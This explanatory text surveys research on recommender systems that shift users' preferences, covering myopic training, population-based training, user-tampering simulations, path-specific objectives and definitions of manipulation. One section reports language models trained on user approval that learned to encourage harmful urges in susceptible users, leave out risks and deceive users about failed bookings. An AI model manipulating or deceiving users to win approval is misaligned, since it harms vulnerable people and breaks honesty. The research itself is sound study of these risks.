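The oracle recommender has exact information about the user's current interests and doesn't plan ahead, yet it soon narrows both its recommendations and the user's strongest interests to the same five items. The optimal oracle maximises clicks over the long run by choosing the items whose appeal grows fastest. The user's interests can therefore drift even when the recommender isn't rewarded for changing them, but planning ahead made the drift much faster.

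Random exploration is only a partial remedy. A little noise in the oracle's choices sped up the drift, because it uncovered items with a higher δ, and only larger amounts slowed it down. Adding five new items at every step stopped the drift for the last three recommenders in the table, but not for either oracle. New items may not help a news app much if its readers' interests attach to topics, because the new stories it gets all day keep covering the same few topics.

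### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

None of this tells us when a learning algorithm will exploit such shifts to score better. Krueger and colleagues separate three conditions:

- An incentive for some behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the measure of performance.
- It is revealed to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance would explain. Otherwise it is hidden.
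- It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way.

Suppose some readers of the news app are much harder to predict than others. The app then has an incentive to drive them away, because its predictions would become more accurate on average. A learner that gets no information about how its choices affect the readership can't learn this, so the incentive is hidden. Even if the incentive is revealed, the learner may not pursue it, for example because it's too hard to learn which stories drive those readers away.

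Setting γ = 0 is supposed to hide every incentive of this kind, since a change in the users can only affect later rewards, which a myopic learner ignores. The recommender may still change its users by accident, because hiding an incentive doesn't forbid the behaviour. Krueger and colleagues think rewarding a recommender for keeping people's preferences fixed is often worse than hiding the incentive, because people also change their minds for good reasons.

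### A dilemma against one's past self

To test whether γ = 0 really hides the incentive, Krueger and colleagues built a very simple environment based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here a single learner plays against its own previous action, which it cannot observe. Its rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
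|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

In either row, defecting raises the current reward by ½ but lowers the next one by 1, so cooperating is better overall whenever γ is above 0.5. Cooperating corresponds to giving up clicks now to get a more profitable user later. A learner with γ = 0 should always defect, and defecting counts as passing this test.

Ordinary learners with γ = 0 almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way to tune learning algorithms. It trains many learners in parallel and, after a set number of steps, replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still had γ = 0, and selection used only the reward from the latest step, but with large populations and frequent selection, the learners often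 cooperated.

A short calculation shows why. If a learner cooperates with probability p at every step, its expected reward is

p − p/2 − ½ = (p − 1)/2

The first term is the reward for having cooperated last time, and the second is the penalty for cooperating now. A learner that cooperates 90% of the time averages a reward of −0.05, while one that cooperates 10% of the time averages −0.45. Training within each learner pushes it towards defection, but selection between learners favours those whose past actions have left them in a good state. Similarly, in a prediction task, deliberately making a bad guess about one number made another number easier to predict at the next step, and population-based training often led learners to do this.

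Krueger and colleagues also showed that the incentive can be revealed without selection. They tested Q-learning with γ = 0 and no population, where the learner keeps the average reward for each action. If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperating or defecting, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½. But the learner usually repeats itself, so most of its experience of defecting comes after defecting (−½), and most of its experience of cooperating comes after cooperating (0). Whenever defecting starts to look better, the learner does it several times in a row, gets −½ each time after the first, and the average for defecting falls again.

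In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. In a larger set of 30 runs that included these five, 10 failed. However, the failures depended on an artificial start. Krueger and colleagues gave each learner one invented memory of a bad result from defecting and set its previous action to "cooperate". Without such a start, the learners always came to defect. The Q-learning result therefore shows that a myopic learner can fail without any outer selection, but not that this is likely.

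### The simulated news service

The next experiment was closer to a real recommender. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each step went as follows:

1. The simulator draws a user, with more loyal types more likely to appear.
2. A small neural network predicts which type of article this user will choose, and the service puts an article in the top position according to those predictions.
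3. The user clicks on an article according to their interests.
4. That user type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in the top article, and its interest in that type of article goes up. The simulator then rescales the type's interests, so the others lose ground.

The experiment tests whether the training method makes the change in readers larger. It can't show that news services change their readers, because the fourth step builds both forms of shift into the simulator. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without population-based training, which here copied the most accurate learners every ten steps.

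With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, and the user base and users' interests changed faster too. Interests also changed more in total. The user base typically collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

Higher accuracy might itself cause more drift, so Krueger and colleagues also compared learners at the same accuracy. Population-based training was associated with more drift of both kinds when accuracy was above 60%, and with less when it was below. They conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the shifts. The overall pattern held as long as the user types started out about equally common and the user base changed faster than users' interests did, which would exclude a service with loyal but impressionable readers.

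### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. It runs several copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. If a learner gives something up to improve its environment, the next learner gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours learners that do this.

In the dilemma, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary learners. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where cooperation still sometimes reached 20%. With context swapping, none of the Q-learning runs learned to cooperate most of the time.

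The method failed in the news simulation. With population-based training, it made no significant difference to the speed or extent of the drift, and without population-based training, it mainly hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because the copies become too different. Each copy starts with the same users, but later one may consist mostly of one type of user and another mostly of a different type, so a learner moved between them makes wrong predictions. A real service that rotated models among separate groups of readers could have the same problem.

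### Myopia and its limits

Myopia removes one reason for a recommender to change its users, the chance that losing clicks now will bring more later. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds that a short horizon also rules out any strategy that takes more steps than the horizon, including the deliberate, multi-step strategies known as user tampering.

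But a myopic recommender still has an incentive to influence users in ways that raise its reward immediately. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, clickbait gets a higher immediate reward but leaves the user disillusioned with the service. Clickbait is the best choice with a one-step horizon, but a longer horizon makes it unattractive by including the later losses. The longer horizon may in turn make slower forms of influence worthwhile, such as encouraging addiction. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence users.

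A myopic recommender can also shift users' preferences by accident. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, point out that removing an incentive to change people's preferences makes a system safe only if those preferences are stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare stable preferences to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but not under random fumbling. Preferences in the model of Jiang and colleagues are not stable, since even random recommendations push them to extremes.

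Finally, a recommender that seems to plan only one step ahead may in effect optimize over a longer horizon. Suppose a service predicts how long each user's session will last after each possible recommendation, always picks the recommendation with the highest prediction, and then retrains the predictor on sessions that its own choices shaped. Carroll and colleagues show that repeating this cycle amounts to a standard reinforcement learning method: retraining estimates Q for the current policy, and picking the highest estimate improves the policy. If the estimates are accurate enough, the cycle converges to the policy that is best over the whole session. The effective horizon is therefore that of the longest-term metric the service predicts. Carroll and colleagues caution that accurate estimates are hard to get, that users and content keep changing, and that services filter and reorder the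 results, all of which may weaken the effect.

A company's choice between models can have a similar effect. For example, the news app might have two models, both with γ = 0. One shows item A, and the other shows item B because it overestimates B's initial appeal. In an A/B test with two recommendations per reader, the model showing A wins by 0.6 expected clicks to 0.5. With thirty recommendations per reader, the model showing B wins by 17.0 to 9.0, and the company adopts the model that changes its readers. Neither model plans ahead, but the test rewards later clicks, as selection did in population-based training.

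Maystre and colleagues ran a long test of this kind, the 60-day podcast test, and Zhang and colleagues ran another for recently released shows, although both teams were openly optimising for the long term. The effect is probably weaker than in the dilemma, where high rates of cooperation required large populations and frequent selection. A company usually compares far fewer models, over weeks.

Shorter tests have a different problem, because they can miss a harmful change in who uses the service. Suppose that 1,000 loyal and 1,000 casual readers join the news app every month, and that 90% of loyal and 50% of casual readers stay from one month to the next. The app then has a steady 10,000 loyal and 2,000 casual readers. A new model changes these rates to 88% and 65%. Readership rises from 12,000 to 12,100 after one month and 12,119 after two, so a two-month test would favour the new model.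 Readership then declines, eventually to about 11,190. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) describes the same pattern in a simulation, where the user population grows for two periods after a new algorithm arrives and then settles at a permanently lower level.

### Recommenders as control systems

Another approach is to model the loop between recommender and user explicitly and design the recommender to keep that loop stable. Engineers use control theory, the mathematics of systems that respond to their own effects, to do this for thermostats and aircraft.

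De Pasquale and colleagues start with a user whose opinion x lies between 0 and 1. Each recommendation has a stance r, also between 0 and 1, and moves the opinion a fraction α of the way towards it:

new x = (1 − α)x + αr

If the recommender shows r = 1 to everyone above 0.5 and r = 0 to everyone else, small differences between users grow. With α = 0.1, ten recommendations move one user from 0.52 to 0.83 and another from 0.48 to 0.17.

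Their first remedy is to replace a share ε of the recommendations with content of a random stance. With ε = 0.2, the average stance shown to someone who stays above 0.5 is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so that person's opinion hovers around 0.9 instead of approaching 1, a modest improvement. In their simulations, more random content reduced polarisation but also reduced engagement, which they assumed to be proportional to x × r. For a better trade-off, they suggest requiring a minimum exposure to each viewpoint and meeting it with items that suit the user in other respects. They acknowledge that their engagement measure leaves out cases where people engage with content because it enrages them.

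Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, ask how much weight a designer can safely put on engagement. Their model covers many users who influence one another on several topics, but one user and one topic are enough to see the main idea. Let x now be an opinion with 0 as neutral, and u the stance of the recommendation. The recommender minimises a cost that builds up over time at the rate

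Px² + Eu² − wxu

P penalises extreme opinions, E penalises strong recommendations, and w rewards engagement, which is high when the recommendation agrees with the user. For a given opinion, the cheapest recommendation at that moment is u = wx/(2E). Substituting it gives a cost of

(P − w²/(4E)) x²

With P = E = 1 and w = 1, this is 0.75x², which is smallest for a neutral user. With w = 3, it is −1.25x², so the recommender scores better as the user becomes more extreme. The sign changes at w² = 4PE. Mariano and Frasca prove a general version of this condition, in which the best policy keeps the loop stable if the engagement weight is small enough relative to the penalties. Above that limit, opinions may grow without bound, or there may be no best policy.

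Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, extend the analysis with a penalty for recommendations far from the user's current opinion. They give examples of each kind of failure, including one in which policies can approach the lowest possible cost but never reach it. A follow-up, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), designs recommenders only for weights within the safe range.

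Unlike a simulation of drift, the condition gives designers something they can check before launch. But it holds only if the model of how opinions change is right. The policies also take each user's opinion as an input, which the news app would have to estimate from clicks.

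## User tampering: changing the user as a route to more clicks

Users can drift even when a recommender gains nothing from it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, goes further in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, arguing that algorithms that maximise clicks over the long term will learn to manipulate people so that their clicks become more predictable. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he adds that people with extreme political views tend to be easier to predict. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes that passage, calls the claim bold and asks what supports it.

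Predictability helps a recommender only if it brings clicks, since a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable. For example, a news reader might be in the mood for one of three equally likely topics each morning, with a 60% chance of clicking on a story about that topic and no chance of clicking on anything else. The app doesn't know which topic it is, so a story about any of the three has a 20% chance of a click. If the reader comes to care about only one topic, the app can get a click 60% of the time, even though the reader's appetite for news has not grown.

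In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) treats user tampering as one case of a general problem. People's preferences change with experience, so a machine built to satisfy them could gradually make them easier to satisfy. A click-maximiser can do this only if its recommendations change users in ways that make them click more, and its algorithm learns that connection.

### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram uses arrows to show what affects what in a decision problem. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw a decision as a square, the quantity to maximise (the utility) as a diamond and any other variable as a circle. An arrow into a decision shows what information the decision-maker has at that point. The arrows never form a loop, so a variable that changes over time needs a separate node for each time step.

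In one example, a recommender chooses which posts to show a user. The posts affect the user's clicks both directly and through the user's opinions. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but not polarising posts that raise clicks by changing the user's opinions.

Everitt and colleagues call the incentive to change opinions an instrumental control incentive. To test for one on a variable X, take an optimal decision and leave it in place, but give X the value it would have had after some other decision d. The incentive exists if this changes the expected utility:

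E[utility, with X as d would have left it] ≠ E[utility]

For example, suppose political posts would get 0.5 clicks per showing over the next week and apolitical posts 0.4, so the best choice is to show political posts. If the user's opinions had instead developed as they would have after apolitical posts, the same political posts would have got only 0.3. Because 0.5 and 0.3 differ, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinions. The effect on opinions also determines the choice here, since without it apolitical posts would get more clicks than political ones.

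Such an incentive is possible exactly when the drawing has a path of arrows from the decision through X to the utility. If there is such a path, whether the incentive exists depends on the numbers chosen.

Kasirzadeh and Evans apply this test to a recommender with a hidden user state θ, the variable that distinguished Alice from Bob. The path that concerns them is:

recommendation Aₜ → hidden user state θₜ₊₁ → recorded state Sₜ₊₂ → reward Rₜ₊₁

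In the news app, a crime story today (Aₜ) makes a reader more worried (θₜ₊₁). The reader opens another crime story tomorrow, the app records the click (Sₜ₊₂), and the click counts as reward (Rₜ₊₁). There is also a harmless path, Aₜ → Sₜ₊₁ → Rₜ, in which the app shows a story that the reader likes and clicks. The designer wants the recommender to use this path, but rewards clicks from both paths equally. A myopic recommender would ignore the later reward, so it would have no incentive to make the reader more worried.

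### Learnable and exploited tampering

A path in the diagram only makes an incentive possible. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender has an instrumental goal to influence θ in a particular way if it can do so and if this would raise its expected reward. They then define two terms:

- User tampering is learnable if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the hidden user state at some step.
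- A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one state, its learned policy π makes a different recommendation from π′. Here π′ is the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences.

Even when tampering is learnable, a recommender may not learn it, for example because training stops too early. Checking whether a recommender exploits tampering requires a world in which recommendations don't change users' preferences. Researchers can simulate such a world, but a company can't create one with real users.

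Taken literally, the definition of exploitation covers more than manipulation, because it includes any policy that depends on influencing users, even if the influence is unplanned or harmless. In the earlier two-item example, a recommender with γ = 0.9 shows item B instead of item A only because B's appeal grows, so it exploits user tampering even if B is a science column that readers are glad to discover. A myopic recommender that switches to B after showing it twice by accident also meets the definition.

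### Tampering with transitions

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that user tampering differs from tampering with the reward function, and that this difference rules out most of the known fixes. The two may look alike because the user's response determines each reward.

Reward-function tampering means changing the rule that turns outcomes into rewards. In the usual model, this rule has parameters whose correct value the learner's actions cannot affect. The learner has only an estimate of that value, which it updates from experience and which determines its rewards, so it can increase its rewards by corrupting the estimate. For instance, a cleaning robot that learns its standards from its owner's comments might get more reward by prompting lenient comments than by cleaning.

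In the news app, a click counts as 1 both before and after a reader becomes anxious, so the reward function stays the same. The reader's probability of clicking changes, and because the app records clicks in its state, that probability is part of the transition probabilities. The reader's interests also have no correct value independent of what the app recommends. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore class user tampering as tampering with transitions.

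Three of the proposed fixes for reward-function tampering assume that the hidden parameters do not affect the next state. A recommender breaks this assumption, because users' interests affect their clicks and the state records those clicks. A designer could make the assumption hold only by removing all evidence of past success from the state, but then the recommender could not learn how its choices affect later rewards.

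A fourth fix does not need the assumption. The designer fits a model of the user's current preferences, freezes it, and rewards the recommender for the clicks the model predicts instead of the user's actual clicks. Everitt and colleagues proposed this for recommenders. According to *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), a recommender has an incentive to change the user's opinions only if its content affects those opinions and the changed opinions affect its reward. When the model is frozen, the changed opinions no longer affect the reward.

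But a frozen model goes out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine a user who becomes interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the service. The user starts clicking on the few political stories that appear, but the recommender keeps showing few of them because its model still predicts little interest.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) raises a different objection. The recommender may still influence opinions in a goal-directed way if the designer fits the click model to past user data. The paper considers a system's behaviour goal-directed if the system would adapt its policy if its actions had different consequences. If posts had affected opinions differently, the past data would have been different, and so would the fitted model and the policy trained on it. Freezing the model stops the recommender from gaining by changing the current user, but the model may already reflect how earlier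 users changed.

### A simulated political feed

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a political feed to test whether a recommender would learn to tamper with its user. At each of 30 steps, the recommender shows one article from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It earns a reward of 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.999, so a click at the end counts for almost as much as one at the start. The state consists only of six counters, which record how many articles from each source the user has seen and how many the user has clicked on, so it doesn't include the user's opinions.

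Five simulated users start with these click probabilities:

| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Articles from the opposing side strengthen a user's existing leaning. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the simulator multiplies that user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random polarisation factor that averages more than 1. The reverse happens when right-wing users see left-wing articles, and the centrist does not change. Kasirzadeh and Evans cap the probabilities at 0.75 because they consider it unrealistic for a user to click on everything from one side.

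Tampering can increase total clicks. Suppose the recommender has already identified the user as the strong-left user, and the polarisation factor is always 1.1. Showing a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one reduces expected clicks now by 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. It also raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing article from 0.40 to 0.44, a gain of 0.04. Since 0.30 / 0.04 = 7.5, eight later left-wing articles more than make up for the initial loss.

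With 30 steps, it pays to do this several times. If the recommender shows all its right-wing articles first and only left-wing ones afterwards, the totals are:

| Right-wing articles shown first | Chance of a click on each later left-wing article | Expected clicks over 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 12.00 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 12.86 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 15.63 |
| 7 | 0.75 (the cap) | 17.95 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 16.00 |

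The recommender gets the most clicks by showing seven articles that this user mostly ignores. These take up almost a quarter of the session, but the recommender ends up with about 50% more clicks.

The simulated recommender had to find out who it was serving, and it learned to do so by Q-learning. Kasirzadeh and Evans then ran the trained policy for 10,000 episodes with each user. With the two left-wing users, it typically went through three phases:

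1. For about the first quarter of the episode, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing articles, and the user's clicks revealed the user's leaning.
2. For about the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, which got few clicks but polarised the user.
3. For the second half, it mostly showed left-wing articles, which now got more clicks.

With right-wing users, the recommender did the reverse. It gave the centrist mainly what they already liked. The same three phases appeared with users absent from training, including more extreme ones, and retraining the recommender several times produced much the same policy.

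### How much the simulation shows

The recommender polarised only the users who could be polarised, using only counts of articles and clicks. If it had simply favoured one source or tried to polarise everyone, it would have treated the centrist differently. There is also no obvious reason to show a left-wing user so many right-wing articles after the first phase except their effect on later clicks.

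Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed this effect and did not fit its size or speed to real users. They based it on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. The simulation shows that a learner can find and use such an effect, but it provides no evidence that real articles have one strong enough to use.

The learning method also makes successful tampering more likely than it would be on a real service. The six counters have about 1.95 million possible combinations, few enough for Q-learning without a neural network. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose this tabular form because it is certain to approach the best policy with enough training. If a neural network had failed to tamper, it might only have been because it had settled on a worse policy. Real recommenders need approximations such as neural networks, and real users'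 opinions also change for reasons unrelated to their feed.

A simple rule earned rewards similar to the learner's. It picked sources at random for the first ten steps, then always showed the source with the highest click rate so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the learner consistently settled on tampering although a safer policy did almost as well. The result also suggests that a service could avoid deliberate tampering with little loss of reward.

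But the simple rule also benefited from polarisation. About three of its ten random articles would come from the opposing side, and with a factor of 1.1 these would raise the strong-left user's 0.40 to 0.53. Training the same learner in a copy of the simulation without the polarising effect would be a cleaner comparison, and is what the definition of exploitation requires.

### Rewarding manipulation directly

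*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), a master's thesis, studies the idea with a neural network and a more detailed model of the user. Each user has a political belief between −1 (far left) and 1 (far right), and the recommender chooses among seven categories of content. Content less than 1 away from the user's belief pulls the belief towards it, and content further away pushes the belief in the opposite direction. Users who rarely click may leave. The recommender receives only the last 100 recommendations and whether the user clicked on each.

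Two of the recommenders had rewards designed to make them manipulate users. One earned reward only for clicks on far-left and far-right content, and the other only for clicks on content near the centre. Sparr used 1,000 users to test these two, a recommender that earned reward for every click, a hand-written rule and random choice.

| Recommender | CTR | Users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17% | 100% |
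| Hand-written rule | 61% | 20% |
| Reward for every click | 60% | 15% |
| Reward only for clicks on extreme content | 59% | 18% |
| Reward only for clicks near the centre | 51% | 23% |

The recommender with a reward for extreme clicks drove the remaining users to both ends of the scale. This shows that a neural network can learn to move simulated opinions a long way. The result is weaker evidence about click-maximisers, because the reward directly encouraged the manipulation. Someone who wanted to polarise the public could use such a reward, but a company that only wanted clicks would have no reason to.

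The recommender rewarded for every click is a better test of Russell's claim, and it did not push users to the extremes. Many of its users ended up near −0.5 or 0.25, with fewer at the far ends. Sparr notes that one could still call this more polarised, because the average distance between users grew.

The two simulations give different results because they model clicks differently. In Sparr's, the chance of a click depends on how far the content is from the user's belief, so an extreme user shown extreme content is no more likely to click than a moderate user shown moderate content. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, polarised users click more. Whether a click reward leads to polarisation therefore depends on how polarisation affects people's clicking, which both simulations had to assume.

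### Language models trained on user approval

Companies can train chatbots on users' reactions much as they train recommenders on clicks. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what this does to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers collected these conversations, trained the model to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and repeated the process with the updated model.

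In one setting, users asked for therapy-like advice about harmful urges, such as taking drugs. Some users were "gameable", meaning they gave good ratings to replies that encouraged the urge. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, while other users' descriptions suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice. This result did not depend on describing users as gullible.

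The policy in the political feed also treated users differently according to what would work on them, but these therapy conversations do not show user tampering. Each lasted a single turn, and the gameable users already wanted encouragement, so the model could win approval without changing them.

In another setting, closer to user tampering, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model's advice affected what they did, and the simulator gave those who went ahead a good experience, which could raise their next rating. Part of the reward therefore depended on a change in the user. Training greatly increased the share of users who took the harmful action, partly because the model learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic.

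The obvious safeguards worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples reduced the harm only a little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but it could also make the behaviour subtler. In a setting where the booking system failed, filtering stopped the model from falsely telling users that their booking had succeeded, but the model learned to talk them out of booking instead.

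Standard tests of flattery and toxicity missed much of the problem. When 2% of users were gameable, the therapy model scored no worse on these tests than it had before training. Averages can also hide harm to a small group of users in recommenders, as they did at Pinterest.

Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. But all the users were simulated, and the main experiments covered only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried training over up to ten turns, but this was unstable and did not significantly increase the harm. Their results are good evidence that training on approval can teach a model to target susceptible users, but they do not show a model slowly changing someone over weeks.

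### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues propose a remedy that generalises the frozen preference model. They call part of the state delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for and if deliberately changing it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are an example, since a designer should not simply reward a recommender for giving people the correct ones. The remedy removes any incentive for the recommender to change the delicate part.

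A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate state. To score a recommendation a, it combines the direct effects of a with the preferences the user would have had after a default recommendation ā:

score of a = expected return with recommendation a and preferences as ā would have left them

If the calculation holds the strong-left user's preferences at (0.40, 0.10, 0.10), showing a right-wing article still loses 0.30 clicks now, but the score no longer includes the gain of 0.04 per later article. A recommender that maximizes this score would therefore not show the article.

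A toy example from Farquhar and colleagues shows how a path-specific objective differs from a penalty. A robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1, and a short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. With a path-specific objective, the robot plans as if the person will stay where they are, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. But if the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short route. A recommender with this kind of objective would respond to a new interest that a reader developed independently, but would have no incentive to create one.

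The designer needs an estimate of how preferences would develop by default, and this estimate must not depend on the recommendation under evaluation. There are three options:

| Estimate | Preferences used in the score | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed state | Those the user has now | Preferences change little during the period |
| State baseline | Those predicted by a rule for natural change | The designer knows how preferences usually develop |
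| Policy baseline | Those the user would have under a trusted policy, such as random recommendations | The designer can simulate the whole system |

Farquhar and colleagues tested all three estimates in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. They treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, because they considered it acceptable to win loyalty through good service. All three reduced the change in interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Loyalty changed about as much as before, as intended. Each estimate added less than 15% to the training time.

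Users' interests still drifted considerably in this simulator. Even random recommendations changed them, and accurate ones changed them faster because they repeated the same topics. A Berkeley-led team, whose work CITRIS describes, instead proposed choosing algorithms that keep users' preferences closer to how they would develop naturally.

### The model of the user it requires

To use a path-specific objective, the news app would need to estimate each reader's current preferences and predict how those preferences would develop by default and how they affect clicks. The app would therefore have to model the hidden user state, which ordinary recommenders leave out.

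A designer can't get this model from experiments alone. An A/B test can compare readers who see a crime story with readers who don't, but it can't show what would happen if the story left readers' preferences alone and still changed everything else, including the app's records. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, ordinary experiments cannot identify the effects that the objective needs. A designer can calculate these effects in a simulator or estimate them with further assumptions, so the result depends on how accurate the simulator or assumptions are.

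The designer must also decide what counts as a preference. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* warns that removing the incentive to control one variable does little if another variable acts as a proxy for it. Suppose the app treats political opinions as delicate but not news-checking habits. If angry readers check the news more often, the app can still gain by making them angry, which may also change their opinions.

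Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest dividing the recommender into parts to avoid the need for such a model. One part would serve user engagement without reinforcement learning, while others would plan ahead for content creators and society. But if a creator's long-term interest includes a growing audience, the part that serves creators could again gain by changing what users want.

Even with a perfect model of the user, a path-specific objective would treat the science column and the frightening crime stories alike. Because the score leaves out the user's growing interest in them, the app would show item A instead of either one.

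## Telling manipulation from acceptable influence

Suppose item B, which gets more clicks each time the app shows it, is an unfamiliar kind of music. The listener starts to enjoy it after a few songs, and a year later it is their favorite music. Now suppose B is instead a stream of stories that make the reader furious, and that the reader comes to crave them. If the click probabilities are those of the earlier two-item example, both cases have the same states, actions, transitions and rewards, so a recommender that learns to show the music would also learn to show the infuriating stories.

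Most people would welcome the music but object to the outrage. Any test that separates them needs information that the click MDP leaves out. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews attempts to define manipulation and organises them around incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Some philosophers instead ask whether people would endorse the desires they act on.

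### Incentive and intent

We can't tell manipulation from acceptable influence by asking whether a system has an incentive to change people, because a recommender gains as much from creating a love of music as from creating a craving for outrage. This test would also condemn useful systems. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of software that chooses the order of maths exercises, which earns reward by changing what students believe about maths and would be useless if it didn't change those beliefs.

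Manipulation also does not require an incentive. An untrained system acting at random could, with very small probability, do everything a skilled manipulator would do. Incentives matter mostly for prevention, because removing one makes training less likely to produce manipulation.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues attribute intent to a system if one can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. They also describe a more detailed test, which Hal Ashton based on criminal law. Under this test, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. A recommender that deliberately gets a listener to like new music meets all four conditions. A myopic recommender that makes someone angrier without predicting that effect fails the third, even though the effect on the person is the same.

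If the definition leaves out intent, a single harmful recommendation would count as manipulation even when the recommender chose the item at random to learn about it. But intent is hard to check. A Q-learning recommender stores estimates of future clicks, with no separate forecast of the user that an auditor could read.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests two legal approaches to this problem: inferring a system's intention from that of its designers, its users or the product itself, or asking whether the effect was foreseeable, as in negligence. A foreseeability test would cover the myopic recommender if the company had good reason to expect its feed to make people angry. It would also cover the music example, unless the test applies only to foreseeable harm.

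### Covertness and harm

Influence is covert to the extent that people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think manipulation probably requires some covertness, because someone who knows about the influence and accepts it has been persuaded. This test is hard to apply to recommenders because hardly anyone understands how they work. The listener doesn't know that the app chose those songs because people grow to like them, so that influence is covert too. And if an app announced that it shows infuriating stories because they keep people reading, some readers would accept this and still get hooked.

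Surveys are a poor way to measure covertness. Respondents may misunderstand the system, or the question may lead them to agree that it influenced them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

Harm does distinguish the music from the outrage, at least on the natural reading of the story. On one definition that Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss, an action harms people if they would have been better off overall without it. But people can be manipulated without being harmed. Making donation the default on organ donor forms greatly increases registrations, partly because people don't make the effort to change it. This bypasses their deliberation, though many would consider the result good. People can also be harmed without being manipulated, as when an honest film recommendation leads to a wasted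 evening.

The definition also requires judging what would have happened otherwise and which outcome is better. This may be easy when someone has become miserable, but it is much harder when someone's politics have moved left or right.

### What the user would endorse

Designers can avoid imposing their own judgement by using the user's. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) builds on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, and second-order desires, such as wanting not to want one. A reader who craves outrage but wishes they didn't has conflicting desires, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, while the listener does not.

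A recommender can't learn this difference from behaviour alone. Suppose someone skips one video and then stops for twelve seconds on another. Brown lists six possible explanations. The person may like such videos and want more. The video may simply have caught their eye, and they may have no preference between the two, prefer the one they skipped, or think both a waste of time. They may have watched it out of hatred, or not watched it at all because their spouse was talking to them. A recommender that records only viewing time would treat all six as interest.

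Services could ask users about their preferences. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest, for example, that Meta could ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, take the answer into account, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. The researchers concede that a platform may have a financial interest in ignoring some answers, and that acting on others might be unethical.

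Asking users in advance which changes in themselves they would accept can rule out good changes. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. She could hardly have asked for this beforehand, yet Brown considers such experiences a valuable source of self-understanding.

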